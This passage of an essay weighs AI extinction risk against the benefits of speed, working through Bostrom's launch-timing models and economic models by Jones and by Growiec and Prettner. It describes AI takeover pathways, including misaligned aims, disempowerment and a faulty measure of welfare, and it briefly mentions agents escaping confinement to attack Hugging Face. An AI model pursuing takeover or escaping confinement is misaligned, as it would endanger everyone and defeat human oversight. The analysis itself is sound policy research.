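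One objection is that investors would die too. An investor who expects her shares to gain $100,000 and values her life at $10 million would accept an extinction risk of up to about 1%. This is much lower than the firm's 9%, but still about sixteen times the level at which humanity breaks even. If she also expects a rival to build the model anyway, selling her shares hardly improves her chance of survival, so she may as well keep them. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the same pressure on developers, who may deploy unsafe AI because they are competing, even though this is in nobody's interest.

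The example shows that a company's willingness to build a model is poor evidence that the risk is acceptable to everyone else, but it does not show that AI is dangerous. If the model's true risk were below 0.06%, humanity would gain from building it, and Andreessen would be right to worry about too little investment.

### Liability, reputation and distrust of regulators

Sacks replies that liability makes companies pay for the harm they cause. Constantin notes that the European Union will apply strict liability to software from 9 December 2026. Under strict liability, a company must pay for damage caused by a defective product even if the victim cannot prove negligence. Hendrycks and colleagues, who fear catastrophe, also want developers to be legally liable for damage their systems cause.

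Liability works when someone survives to sue and the company can afford to pay. If Anthropic paid out the full $1.4 trillion valuation it sought, each of 8 billion people would get about $175, and after an extinction there would be no one to pay. Liability for smaller accidents could still give companies a reason to fix faults that might later cause a disaster, but only if the smaller accidents come first and have the same causes.

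Relying on reputation has a similar weakness. A company whose AI frightens people may lose customers, which gives it a reason to prevent visible failures, but the organisations responsible for Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and the Challenger space shuttle also had strong reasons to avoid disaster. In September, investors sold shares when AI companies promised more caution. One day of trading is little evidence about safety, but it suggests that financial pressure can push companies to go faster.

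Accelerationists have a stronger case when they argue that regulators would do worse. Sacks says Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", referring to the American state offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. Andreessen argues in *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026) that many of the biggest barriers to progress are institutional, including regulation. Jezos and bayeslord add that regulators rely on models too simple for the systems they try to control, and that corruption at the top spoils everything below it.

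These objections are serious because a market failure does not prove that a government would do better. An agency could approve a dangerous model or block a harmless one. Fortune (2026) answered Sacks in August by pointing out that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. That comparison is limited because aviation regulators improved their rules by studying crashes, while neither AI regulators nor markets could learn from an extinction.

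Distrust of regulators is a good reason to prefer simple limits and to be careful about who enforces them. It justifies having no limit only if every workable limit would do more harm than it prevents, and listing the ways agencies fail does not establish that.

### More investment or unlimited investment

Andreessen wants intelligence and energy to feed each other, and wants to "drive them both to infinity". His history supports a more modest claim, that investment in technology has done far more good than harm so far. But a limit stops only the next investment, which may be harmful even if past investment has been excellent on average.

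Money for AI can also buy chips to run existing models in hospitals, fund research into how models work, or pay to train a system more capable than any that exists. A government could limit only the training of more capable systems. ABC News reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects progress under pacing to remain rapid, though slower than it could otherwise be, because monitoring and other safety measures have significant costs.

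Still, a slowdown that costs investors nothing may not slow AI development much. According to 凤凰网, an analyst at the financial firm DA Davidson told investors he would be convinced that Anthropic was serious about slowing down if it delayed its share sale or went six months without pretraining, the long first stage of building a new model.

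## Weighing lives saved by AI against the chance that everyone dies

How to weigh the lives that faster AI could save against the risk of extinction depends on whose lives matter. On a person-affecting view, the only effects that matter are those on people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. On an impersonal view, it is also a loss if future people never exist. Nick Bostrom has worked out how to trade speed against safety on each view, and the two answers are very different.

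### If future people count

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom estimated that every second of delay in settling our supercluster of galaxies prevents more than ten trillion future human lives. The supercluster contains perhaps ten trillion stars, and he supposed that each could support ten billion people.

But delay would lose far less of the future than extinction would. If a good future would last a billion years and be equally valuable throughout, a delay of ten million years would lose 1% of its value. Lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would make up for that loss. Because galaxies last for billions of years, Bostrom put the value of that one point at more than ten million years of delay. He concluded that anyone who wants as many good lives as possible should care most about existential risk, the risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's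 potential.

On this view, the time lost to even a thousand-year pause would hardly matter. The main drawback would be that other dangers, such as nuclear war, might destroy humanity during the pause.

Critics of this reasoning say that nobody can predict a policy's effects over billions of years, and that nobody would accept such a forecast as a reason to start a war or change a housing law. This objection is a good reason to distrust most claims about the distant future. It has less force against claims about extinction, because the main long-term effect, that there would be no more people, is easy to predict.

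Bostrom noted in the same paper that the conclusion changes on the person-affecting view, which counts only people alive today. Speed then matters as well as safety, because some of those people could die before they benefit from new technology.

### If only people alive today count

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out what this view implies for AI. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a risky operation. He rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, which a healthy person can decline to play. About 170,000 people die every day, and without a great advance in medicine nearly everyone else alive today will die within several decades. Superintelligence might provide that advance by curing diseases and reversing ageing.

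His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, people have 40 years left on average, roughly world life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). If the launch goes well, medicine keeps everyone's yearly chance of dying at about 0.07%, that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. People would then live about another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

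Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching gives people (1 − x) × 1,400 more years on average, and never launching gives them 40. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The threshold depends on how much longer and better life would become. If superintelligence added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, they would count as 120, and the threshold would be 67%.

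The model reaches 97% partly because it treats 1,400 years of life as exactly 35 times as valuable as 40. Most people don't value their lives that way. As Bostrom points out, few would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately. The model also leaves out the option of launching later, when the risk might be lower.

### How long to wait

In Bostrom's next model, people can delay the launch. Some people who might otherwise have lived for centuries die during the delay, but safety work may lower the risk that everyone dies. He assumes that this risk falls by a fixed percentage each year, so at 10% a year, a 20% risk becomes 18% after one year and 16.2% after two. He also assumes that everyone has a 2.5% chance of dying each year before the launch, because that leaves people 40 more years on average.

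The best time to launch is when another year of waiting would lose as many expected years of life as it would gain. If p is the starting risk, r is the continuous rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, the best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

If the best delay comes out negative, it is best to launch at once. For a 20% risk and 10% yearly progress, r is 0.105, m₀ is 0.025 and m₁ is 0.0007. The fraction in brackets is then about 1.07, its logarithm is 0.071, and the best delay is 0.67 years, or eight months.

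| Yearly safety progress | 5% starting risk | 20% starting risk | 50% starting risk | 80% starting risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

When the risk of extinction is low, safety work can't reduce it by much, so delaying AI is rarely worthwhile. If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, delay is worthwhile only when the starting risk is above about 19%. If the risk falls very quickly, the best delay is short because the risk soon becomes small. If it falls very slowly, delay is often pointless, although a very high starting risk can justify waiting for decades.

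### A simple case

A rougher calculation uses the actual number of deaths, about 170,000 a day. That is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the 8.2 billion people alive. If these people would have lived for centuries after a successful launch, dying during a year's delay deprives them of about as much life as dying in the launch would have. Before any discounting, the delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the extinction risk by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

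Suppose launching today carries a 10% risk of killing everyone, and a year of safety work would lower it to 8%. During that year 62 million people would die, but the lower risk would save 2% of 8.2 billion people, or 164 million, on average, so waiting is better. If the work would lower the risk only to 9.5%, it would save 41 million on average, and launching is better. The break-even reduction is slightly below 0.75 percentage points, because some of those who die during the wait would have died in the launch anyway. This example does not estimate how much a year of work would actually reduce the risk.

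Bostrom's model also makes short delays look deadlier than they are. His 2.5% yearly death rate is more than three times the real one, because most deaths happen in old age and most people are not old. His assumption gives the right average lifespan but puts too many of the deaths in the next few years. With a death rate of 0.75% in his formula, the best delay for a 20% risk and 10% progress grows from eight months to about eleven years. The true figure would be somewhat shorter, since the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but it would still be years rather than months.

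### Discounting, better lives and extra years

Bostrom makes the model more realistic in three steps. He first discounts the future by 3% a year, so a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth as much as a year today. This usually favours waiting, because it shrinks the value of the centuries people might gain but barely reduces that of the years they might lose soon.

He then assumes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life now, which favours launching earlier. But however good that life would be, people can enjoy it only if they survive the launch, so a big enough risk is still worth reducing first.

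Finally, he makes each extra year worth less to someone who already has many, which makes people more cautious. Using a typical estimate from health economics, he values x years in proportion to x^0.74. Without discounting, 1,400 years would then be worth about 14 times as much as 40, rather than 35 times.

| Starting risk, yearly progress | Basic model | With discounting | And better lives | And diminishing value |
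|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | Launch at once | 1.1 years |
| 50%, 1% | Launch at once | 29 years | Launch at once | 4.4 years |
| 50%, 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50%, 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 80%, 1% | 14.3 years | 76 years | 27 years | 32 years |

Bostrom considers the basic result robust because the delays mostly remain modest. That is fair when safety progress is fast. When it is slow, the choice of discount rate, which is subjective, can change the best policy for a 50% risk from launching immediately to waiting 29 years.

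A modest delay can also leave a lot of risk. In the last version of the model, someone who starts with a 50% risk of killing everyone and reduces it by 10% a year should launch after 8.4 years, when the risk is still about 21%.

### Why Bostrom favours hurrying and then pausing

So far, safety work has progressed at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks it would speed up once a developer had built superintelligence but not yet deployed it widely. Researchers can study only weaker systems now, but they could then test the superintelligence itself under confinement and use its abilities to help make it safe. He calls this speedup a "safety windfall" and expects it to fade as researchers solve the easier problems.

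In one scenario, the capability already exists, and safety work reduces the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five more years, and 2% after that. The best pause before deployment is 3.6 months if the starting risk is 5%, 1.3 years if it is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it is 80%.

If a year of safety work is most useful after the capability exists, it makes sense to reach the capability sooner and then pause before launching. Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In another scenario, superintelligence is five years away and the risk is 20%. If people could speed up development as much as they liked, they should reach the capability immediately, pause for 1.3 years and then launch, 3.7 years before superintelligence would otherwise have been available.

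The pauses in the first scenario end exactly when one of his assumed phases ends, after 0.3, 1.3 or 6.3 years. The conclusion that a pause should be brief therefore depends largely on his assumption that fast progress will be brief. If researchers kept making fast progress for five years, a longer pause would be worthwhile. By his figures, the first 1.3 years cut a 20% risk only to about 10%, so a launch at the best time would still have a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone.

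The strategy also works only if a developer can stop at the right moment and keep the finished system confined. OpenAI could not confine the much weaker agents that attacked Hugging Face.

Using safety tests to decide when to launch could work better than fixing any date in advance. Bostrom adds a version in which nobody knows the starting risk and systems are tested periodically, with dangerous ones more likely to fail. The best policy is then to launch soon after a run of passes and to wait after failures. His tests can separate terrible systems from passable ones, but they rarely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They also help only if the people in charge are willing to act on bad results.

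### Who would gain from an early launch

Some people alive today have more reason than others to want advanced AI soon. A healthy 20-year-old can wait decades for a safer launch, while someone with terminal cancer cannot. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and often less time to wait. If a government gives extra weight to the interests of the worst off, as many theories of justice recommend, the best launch date is earlier.

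One reply is that a person who has lived to 70 has had a full life, so further years matter less. That would favour the young and launching superintelligence later. Bostrom answers that people tend to undervalue late life because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study shows that very old people want to go on living, but the researchers did not ask whether they would risk their grandchildren's lives to do so.

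### Killing most people so that the rest live longer

In a footnote to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that the risk in his model could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. This led one reader to object in the comments that if a 97% chance of killing everyone is worth taking, then so is killing 97% of people for certain so that the remaining 3% can live 1,400 years. The average number of years is the same, but almost everyone would find the second option monstrous. The reader added that anyone who cares about future generations should think the gamble is even worse than the certain killing, because the surviving 3% could have descendants.

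Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. It leaves out how years are distributed among people and the diminishing value of extra years, both of which he discusses later. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting technology advance, and that such a lottery would leave survivors and victims with very unequal lives.

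The first part of this reply answers the objection about 97%, but the same objection applies to the later models, with smaller numbers. Under the basic delay model, with a 50% starting risk and 5% yearly progress, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 32%. The corresponding deal would kill about a third of humanity. A developer who knowingly launches a system with a 32% chance of killing everyone is also doing more than letting technology advance.

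### Children and the survival of humanity

Most people want their children to live on after them, and many want humanity to continue. Bostrom thinks the effects of love for family roughly cancel out, because grandparents may want a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, while the grandchildren may want an earlier one for the sake of their grandparents. This argument covers only living relatives. In the comments, he accepted that the wish for the world not to end would need a separate analysis, which he had set aside.

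Caring about future generations can lengthen the best delay a great deal. The reader who raised the 97% objection rebuilt the delay model and tested what would happen if people gave up a tenth of their own life expectancy to make those generations more likely to exist. If the risk of extinction started at 20% and fell by 10% a year, the best delay grew from eight months to eleven years. Life expectancy dropped from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch dropped from about 19% to about 6%. If people gave up half their life expectancy, the best delay was at least 28 years in every case Bostrom tabulated.

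Whether people would make such a sacrifice is uncertain. Another commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed to falling birth rates and to a study by Schubert and colleagues, in which participants did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked in plain terms. Others replied that governments plan for nuclear waste centuries ahead, and that any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if the last generation lived happily. Both sides can be right, because people may care far less about posterity than about themselves and still care enough to give up a tenth of a very long life.

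### Consent

A developer who launches superintelligence risks everyone's life, whereas a heart patient who chooses surgery risks only his own. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds it shocking that Bostrom does not discuss consent. He grants that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent first.

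Häggström also doubts that people's real preferences resemble those assumed in the model. He expects that most ordinary people would find it absurd to be asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, and that few would accept even 1%. He rejects as paternalistic the idea of launching anyway because people are confused about what they want.

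Bostrom answered a similar complaint in the comments. He argued that a patient who makes the final decision can still use an analysis of the risks, and so can humanity, whoever ought to decide. This is a good defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't show that anyone may act on the result, so it doesn't answer Häggström's demand for consent.

Restriction also raises a problem of consent. A dying patient who would gladly take the risk has not agreed to a delay that rules out a cure in her lifetime. A vote would let the majority overrule her, just as an early launch would let a company overrule everyone else. But delay is a lesser imposition than extinction, because most people would still be able to decide later whether to take the risk.

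### Whether people would get the extra years

The 1,400-year figure is an assumption. Critics of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* called it arbitrary, and Bostrom agreed that he had picked it "somewhat arbitrarily" to make a point. He considers it conservative because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and other deaths unrelated to ageing.

Doubt about the 1,400-year figure alone lowers the simple rule's threshold less than one might expect. If a successful launch has only a one-in-ten chance of giving people 1,400 years, and otherwise leaves them with the usual 40, the average is 176 years and the threshold falls from 97% to 77%. If the chance is one in a hundred, the threshold falls to about 25%. These thresholds are still high because the rule gives full weight to a small chance of a very long life, which a cautious person would refuse to do.

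Unequal access would matter much more. One commenter imagined that only 3,000 billionaires got the treatment. In that case, average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours, and the risk worth taking would be about 0.001%.

Medicine might also extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that this would favour longer delays. He thinks that if people became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years might make sense, because most of them would still be alive. Critics complained that he tested this possibility without estimating how likely it is. That estimate is needed to judge how far the possibility should change the best date.

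The models also leave out lives worse than death. Some commenters feared that a few powerful people might control a superintelligence and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. In that case, a launch could go badly without killing anyone, and the years that followed should count as a loss.

### Whether AI successors could take humanity's place

Some supporters of acceleration accept that the distant future matters but deny that AI threatens it. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave nothing intelligent behind, but an AI that did so would still exist, and might build its own civilisation and spread through the galaxies. On this argument, human extinction by AI would be a terrible loss for the eight billion people now alive, but we would not lose the trillions of future lives described in *Astronomical Waste*. The argument implies that we should weigh the danger to people alive today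 against the lives that AI could save.

They add that an AI strong enough to kill everyone would also be strong enough to cure diseases. One proponent would gladly delay AI for a year to lower the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not for a decade to lower it by one. Both judgements fit the earlier arithmetic, in which a decade of delay loses about as many lives as a 7.5-point increase in extinction risk would be expected to.

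The argument depends on AI successors having lives worth living. If they had no conscious experience, they might fill the galaxies with machinery without anyone there to enjoy it. Proponents reply that there is no good reason to think only biological brains can be conscious. But a conscious AI could still have aims that leave little room for anything we would recognise as good. Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers this outcome, because it includes the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential as well as extinction.

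Suppose someone who holds the impersonal view is 90% sure that a future of AI successors would be as good as a human one, and thinks it would otherwise be worthless. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is then worth a tenth as much as before, but that is still worth a delay of a million years. For speed to matter again, she would have to be almost certain about the successors, or give up the impersonal view's reliance on enormous numbers.

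Proponents of acceleration often say that a delay counts only if it permanently changes the distant future, and that it may only postpone a world run by AI. This is a fair objection to a pause that achieves nothing. But if people used the time to learn how to make AI share their aims, the effect on the future could last as long as the AI did.

### Treating one moral view as a policy

A result that holds under one moral view is not enough to recommend a government policy. Bostrom cautions that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". He notes that no one controls when superintelligence arrives, and that a badly designed pause could itself do harm.

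Häggström does not think the warning is enough. He accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. Here the bold claim would be that we should hurry, and the modest one that hurrying is best if only people alive today count. Bostrom states that condition early and clearly, but he later says that surgery is the appropriate comparison for superintelligence without repeating it. When a commenter predicted that people would quote the paper this way, Bostrom agreed that this was plausible.

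It is better to check whether the two moral views disagree about the choice at hand, which depends on the size of the risk. If the risk is 0.4%, close to the superforecasters' median, even a year's delay that removed it completely would not be worthwhile on the person-affecting view, because 0.4 is less than 0.75. If the risk is 5%, the delay must remove about a seventh of it to be worthwhile. If the risk is 50%, as Irving believes, removing less than a hundredth of it would be enough. On the impersonal view, a year's delay is worthwhile in all three cases if it lowers the total risk of extinction at all.

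Someone who thinks the risk of extinction is high can support a useful delay without first deciding how much future people matter, but someone who thinks the risk is very low has to answer that question.

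## Weighing economic growth against extinction

Supporters of fast development also expect AI to make people much richer, and economists have tried to work out how much extinction risk that would justify. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, sets out a simple model of the choice. The journal *American Economic Review: Insights* published the paper in 2024.

### When growth is worth the risk

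To compare money with lives, Jones needs a price for a year of life. US government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million when they write safety rules. Economists call this the value of a statistical life and infer it from what people pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. A typical 40-year-old has about 40 years left, so a year of life is worth about $250,000. That is roughly six times the $40,000 that Jones assumes an average American consumes each year.

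In his simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by a fraction g and has a chance δ of killing everyone. Another year is worthwhile as long as

δ × v ≤ g,

where v is the value of a year of life divided by yearly consumption. Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year. With v at 6, a 1% yearly risk costs the equivalent of 6% of consumption, so people should use AI. A 2% risk costs 12%, so they should not even start. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", but they show how easily the answer can change.

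Life becomes more valuable relative to extra income as people get richer, so at some point further growth stops being worth the risk of extinction. How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, which is how quickly the benefit of extra income shrinks as income rises.

### How quickly extra income loses value

A utility function gives a number for how good a year of life is at each level of consumption. Its curvature, γ, measures how fast extra income loses value. If a woman's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to her when γ is 1, a quarter as much when γ is 2, and an eighth as much when γ is 3. Jones uses

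u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or u(c) = ū + ln c when γ = 1.

He sets today's consumption, c, to 1 and the utility of being dead to 0. He then chooses the constant ū so that a year of life today is worth six years of consumption. Utility is then 6 + ln c for a curvature of 1 (logarithmic utility) and 7 − 1/c for a curvature of 2.

| Consumption | Utility, curvature 1 | Utility, curvature 2 |
|---|---|---|
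| Today's level | 6 | 6 |
| Twice as high | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| 10 times as high | 8.3 | 6.9 |
| 55 times as high | 10 | 6.98 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 7 |

If AI brings 10% yearly growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, the best choice under logarithmic utility is to use it for 40 years. Consumption would rise 55-fold, and the total chance of extinction would be about one in three. If utility has a curvature of 2, meaning that extra consumption loses value faster as people get richer, it is best to stop after 4.5 years. By then, consumption would have risen by 57% and the total risk would have reached 4%.

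### The same gamble with two curvatures

In Jones's second model, launching AI carries a one-time extinction risk, δ. If people survive, consumption grows by 10% a year instead of 2%. With or without AI, each person has a 1% chance of dying each year from ordinary causes. Jones discounts the future by another 1% a year, after allowing for births, so utility t years from now counts e^(−0.02t) times as much as utility today.

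Launching AI is better if (1 − δ) times total utility with AI is greater than total utility without it, where δ is the chance that the launch kills everyone, assumed here to be 10%. At a growth rate of g, total utility is 6/0.02 + g/0.02² for logarithmic utility and 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + g) for a curvature of 2.

| | Curvature 1 | Curvature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total utility without AI | 350 | 325 |
| Total utility with AI, if people survive | 550 | 341.7 |
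| The same, reduced by the 10% risk | 495 | 307.5 |
| Better choice | Launch | Do not launch |
| Highest acceptable risk | 36% | 4.9% |

The AI is equally dangerous and equally productive in both columns. The only difference is how much people value becoming very rich.

### Unlimited wealth and longer life

If the utility function has a curvature of 2, no amount of consumption can raise the utility of a year above 7. Ordinary growth without AI would raise the discounted average utility of a year to 6.5. Unlimited wealth would therefore add only 0.5, so the highest extinction risk worth taking for it is 1 − 6.5/7, or 7.1%.

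Logarithmic utility has no upper limit, so infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that economists usually assume a curvature above 1. But anyone who chooses a curvature because it rules out such gambles can't use the model as independent evidence against them.

Longer life changes the answer because extra years don't lose value the way extra money does. A rich person gains little utility from another million dollars but a full year's utility from another year alive. To test this, Jones supposes that AI halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

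| Curvature | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If the risk is 0.4%, launching is worthwhile in every case in the table. If it is 50%, launching is worthwhile only if utility is nearly logarithmic and either consumption is unlimited or people live longer. At 5%, the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the answer depends on the curvature of utility and the medical gains.

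As in Bostrom's life-years models, the high figures in the last column depend on an assumed gain in lifespan, here a doubling.

### Stricter limits in *The Economics of p(doom)*

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider dangers that are present when AI is launched and dangers that appear later. They divide the future into four uncertain steps. AI that can do all economically valuable work may arrive. If it does, it may take over the most important decisions. If it takes over, its aims may conflict with human welfare from the start. If they don't, they may come to do so later, when people can no longer correct them. If each step has a 50% probability, the total chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment is about 19%.

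They describe several ways an AI takeover could end badly. The AI might not value people at all, or it might pursue a faulty measure of human welfare that leaves out something essential, such as fresh water, or includes something lethal. It might overlook the side effects of rapid growth until they become deadly. It might also stop working after people have come to depend on it.

Growiec and Prettner then ask what a benevolent social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who wants the best for everyone, should accept. In their main case, they assume yearly growth of 30% after a takeover and 1.75% without one, with a discount rate of 3%. They prefer a curvature of 1.5 because most studies of how people treat risk and income estimate it to be above 1.

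| Curvature | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction | Earliest acceptable date for certain extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything below 100% | 20 years after takeover |
| 1 | 45% | 42 years |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years |

If the danger instead keeps growing without limit as people consume more, the planner would never choose AI at a curvature of 1.5.

### Quoting a limit without its curvature

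The extinction risk that is acceptable in economic models depends heavily on the assumed curvature of the utility function, which is how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. Someone could accurately cite a one-in-three chance to support accelerating AI or a limit of 0.28% to oppose it, but neither figure means much without the curvature assumed.

Curvature doesn't explain the whole difference. In Jones's model, a 4.9% risk is acceptable at a curvature of 2, which should make people more cautious than the curvature of 1.5 that Growiec and Prettner use to get 0.28%. The two papers also value life very differently. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of what a person needs to survive, and their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that amount. At a curvature of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption,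 compared with six in Jones's model. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, that is about $17 million per year of life instead of $250,000.

If we replace this value with Jones's but keep the original growth rates, discount rate and curvature, the highest acceptable risk rises from 0.28% to about 16%. The 0.28% figure is therefore weak evidence that ordinary caution about money rules out nearly all extinction risk.

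Even a good estimate of the utility function's curvature might not apply to extinction. Economists estimate curvature from choices such as how people save and work. Growiec and Prettner call applying it to humanity's survival "uncharted territory", because someone may be more cautious about her income than about extinction, or the reverse.

### Assumptions about growth

Neither paper predicts how fast the economy would grow. If AI raised growth in Jones's second model to 4% instead of 10%, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 36% to 12.5% with logarithmic utility, and from 4.9% to 2.5% with a curvature of 2. Todd found that forecasters who expected AI to have little effect on economic output have mostly been right so far. That does not rule out much faster growth later, but it is a reason to check the conclusion at lower growth rates.

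Growiec and Prettner also assume that only a takeover could bring explosive growth, because human decision-makers would slow the economy. In their account, powerful AI under human control would bring some extra growth without the risk of a takeover, but their calculations compare a takeover with growth of only 1.75%. If controlled AI could deliver much of the benefit, people would have less reason to risk a takeover, and the highest acceptable risk would be lower.

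### One planner deciding for everyone

*Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model*, a commentary on the first paper, calls the assumption that society can decide collectively "a big if". Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders or company heads to make the decision, and think such people may be unusually willing to risk extinction. If so, logarithmic utility may be more useful for predicting developers' choices than for judging what they should choose.

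A model with a single planner and one average level of consumption also leaves out who gains. If the curvature is 2 and AI gives a tenth of the population unlimited wealth but everyone else only ordinary growth, the highest acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to about 0.8%. It falls because most people would face the danger without getting any of the extra wealth.

Poorer people may have good reason to accept more risk if they share in the growth. In the simplest model with a curvature of 2, an average American should accept a yearly risk of up to 1.7% for 10% growth. Someone who consumes half as much should accept up to 4%, and someone who consumes twice as much should accept less than 0.8%. Jones bases his figures on the average American, who is much richer than most of the people extinction would kill.

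### How discounting makes certain extinction acceptable

Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept certain extinction after 196 years because of the 3% discount rate. At that rate, a year of life 196 years from now counts for about 0.28% as much as a year now, and everything after that date makes up about 0.28% of the value of the whole future. The planner gives that up in exchange for faster growth in the meantime.

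Some discounting makes sense because something else might destroy humanity first. If that were the only reason, a 3% rate would mean expecting humanity to last about 33 years. Growiec and Prettner think humanity would last at least a few hundred thousand years if it faced only natural dangers, and that including nuclear and biological weapons would shorten this by a factor of 10 to 100. Most of the 3% must therefore come from something else, such as impatience, which is a poor reason for a benevolent planner to treat the deaths of people in 2250 as almost unimportant. At a rate of 0.2%, the earliest acceptable date moves to 3,567 years after takeover.

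Lowering the discount rate can make the planner either more or less cautious about immediate extinction. At a curvature of 1.5, cutting the rate from 3% to 0.2% lowers the highest acceptable risk from 0.28% to 0.08%. With logarithmic utility, the same cut raises the highest acceptable risk from 45% to 88%, because enormous future incomes then count for more. Jones finds that longer life can also raise the acceptable risk. If AI halves the death rate and brings unlimited consumption, even a 90% risk is acceptable at a curvature of 3 when the discount rate is low enough to give the distant future great weight.

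### Spending money to lower the risk

People can also pay to make AI safer, an option Jones left out of his first paper. In his second, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that someone will build advanced AI and asks how much to spend on reducing the danger.

At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year of US gross domestic product (GDP) per person, about $85,000. Spread over twenty years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or between 5% and 6% of GDP. This is the most people should pay to remove the whole risk. Jones compares this figure with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a death rate of around 0.3%, although he does not claim that 4% was the right amount.

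He then allows for the possibility that spending works poorly. In his main case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone within a decade. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. With a curvature of 2 and no weight on future generations, he concludes that the country should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. He also runs 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best share of GDP to spend averages 8.1% and is at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations. It is zero in a third, where the risk is very low or spending does little to reduce it.

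These shares look too high given Jones's own value of life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost each person about $134,000 and lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth only about $33,000 per person. The formula appears to include the benefit of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. The simulations use the same formula, so their average is doubtful too.

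Spending 1% of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $8,500. At a value of $10 million per life, this is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 0.085 percentage points. The spending would have to remove just under a hundredth of the risk if the risk is 10%, but just over a fifth if it is 0.4%. Nobody has measured how much risk a given amount of safety work removes, so a recommendation to spend 1% of GDP depends on a guess about this.

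Current spending is far lower. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that 1% of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, and that Jones thinks the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". The donors listed in the *AI safety funder bulletin* gave about $550 million to AI safety in 2025 and expected to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. These totals may count some grants twice, and they leave out spending by governments and AI companies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts private investment in AI in the United States at $285.9 billion in 2025.

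The case for spending more than donors are expected to give in 2026 is much stronger than the case for spending 8% of GDP. If Americans alone paid to double that total for ten years, each would pay about $50. That would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by at least 0.0005 percentage points, or one in 200,000.

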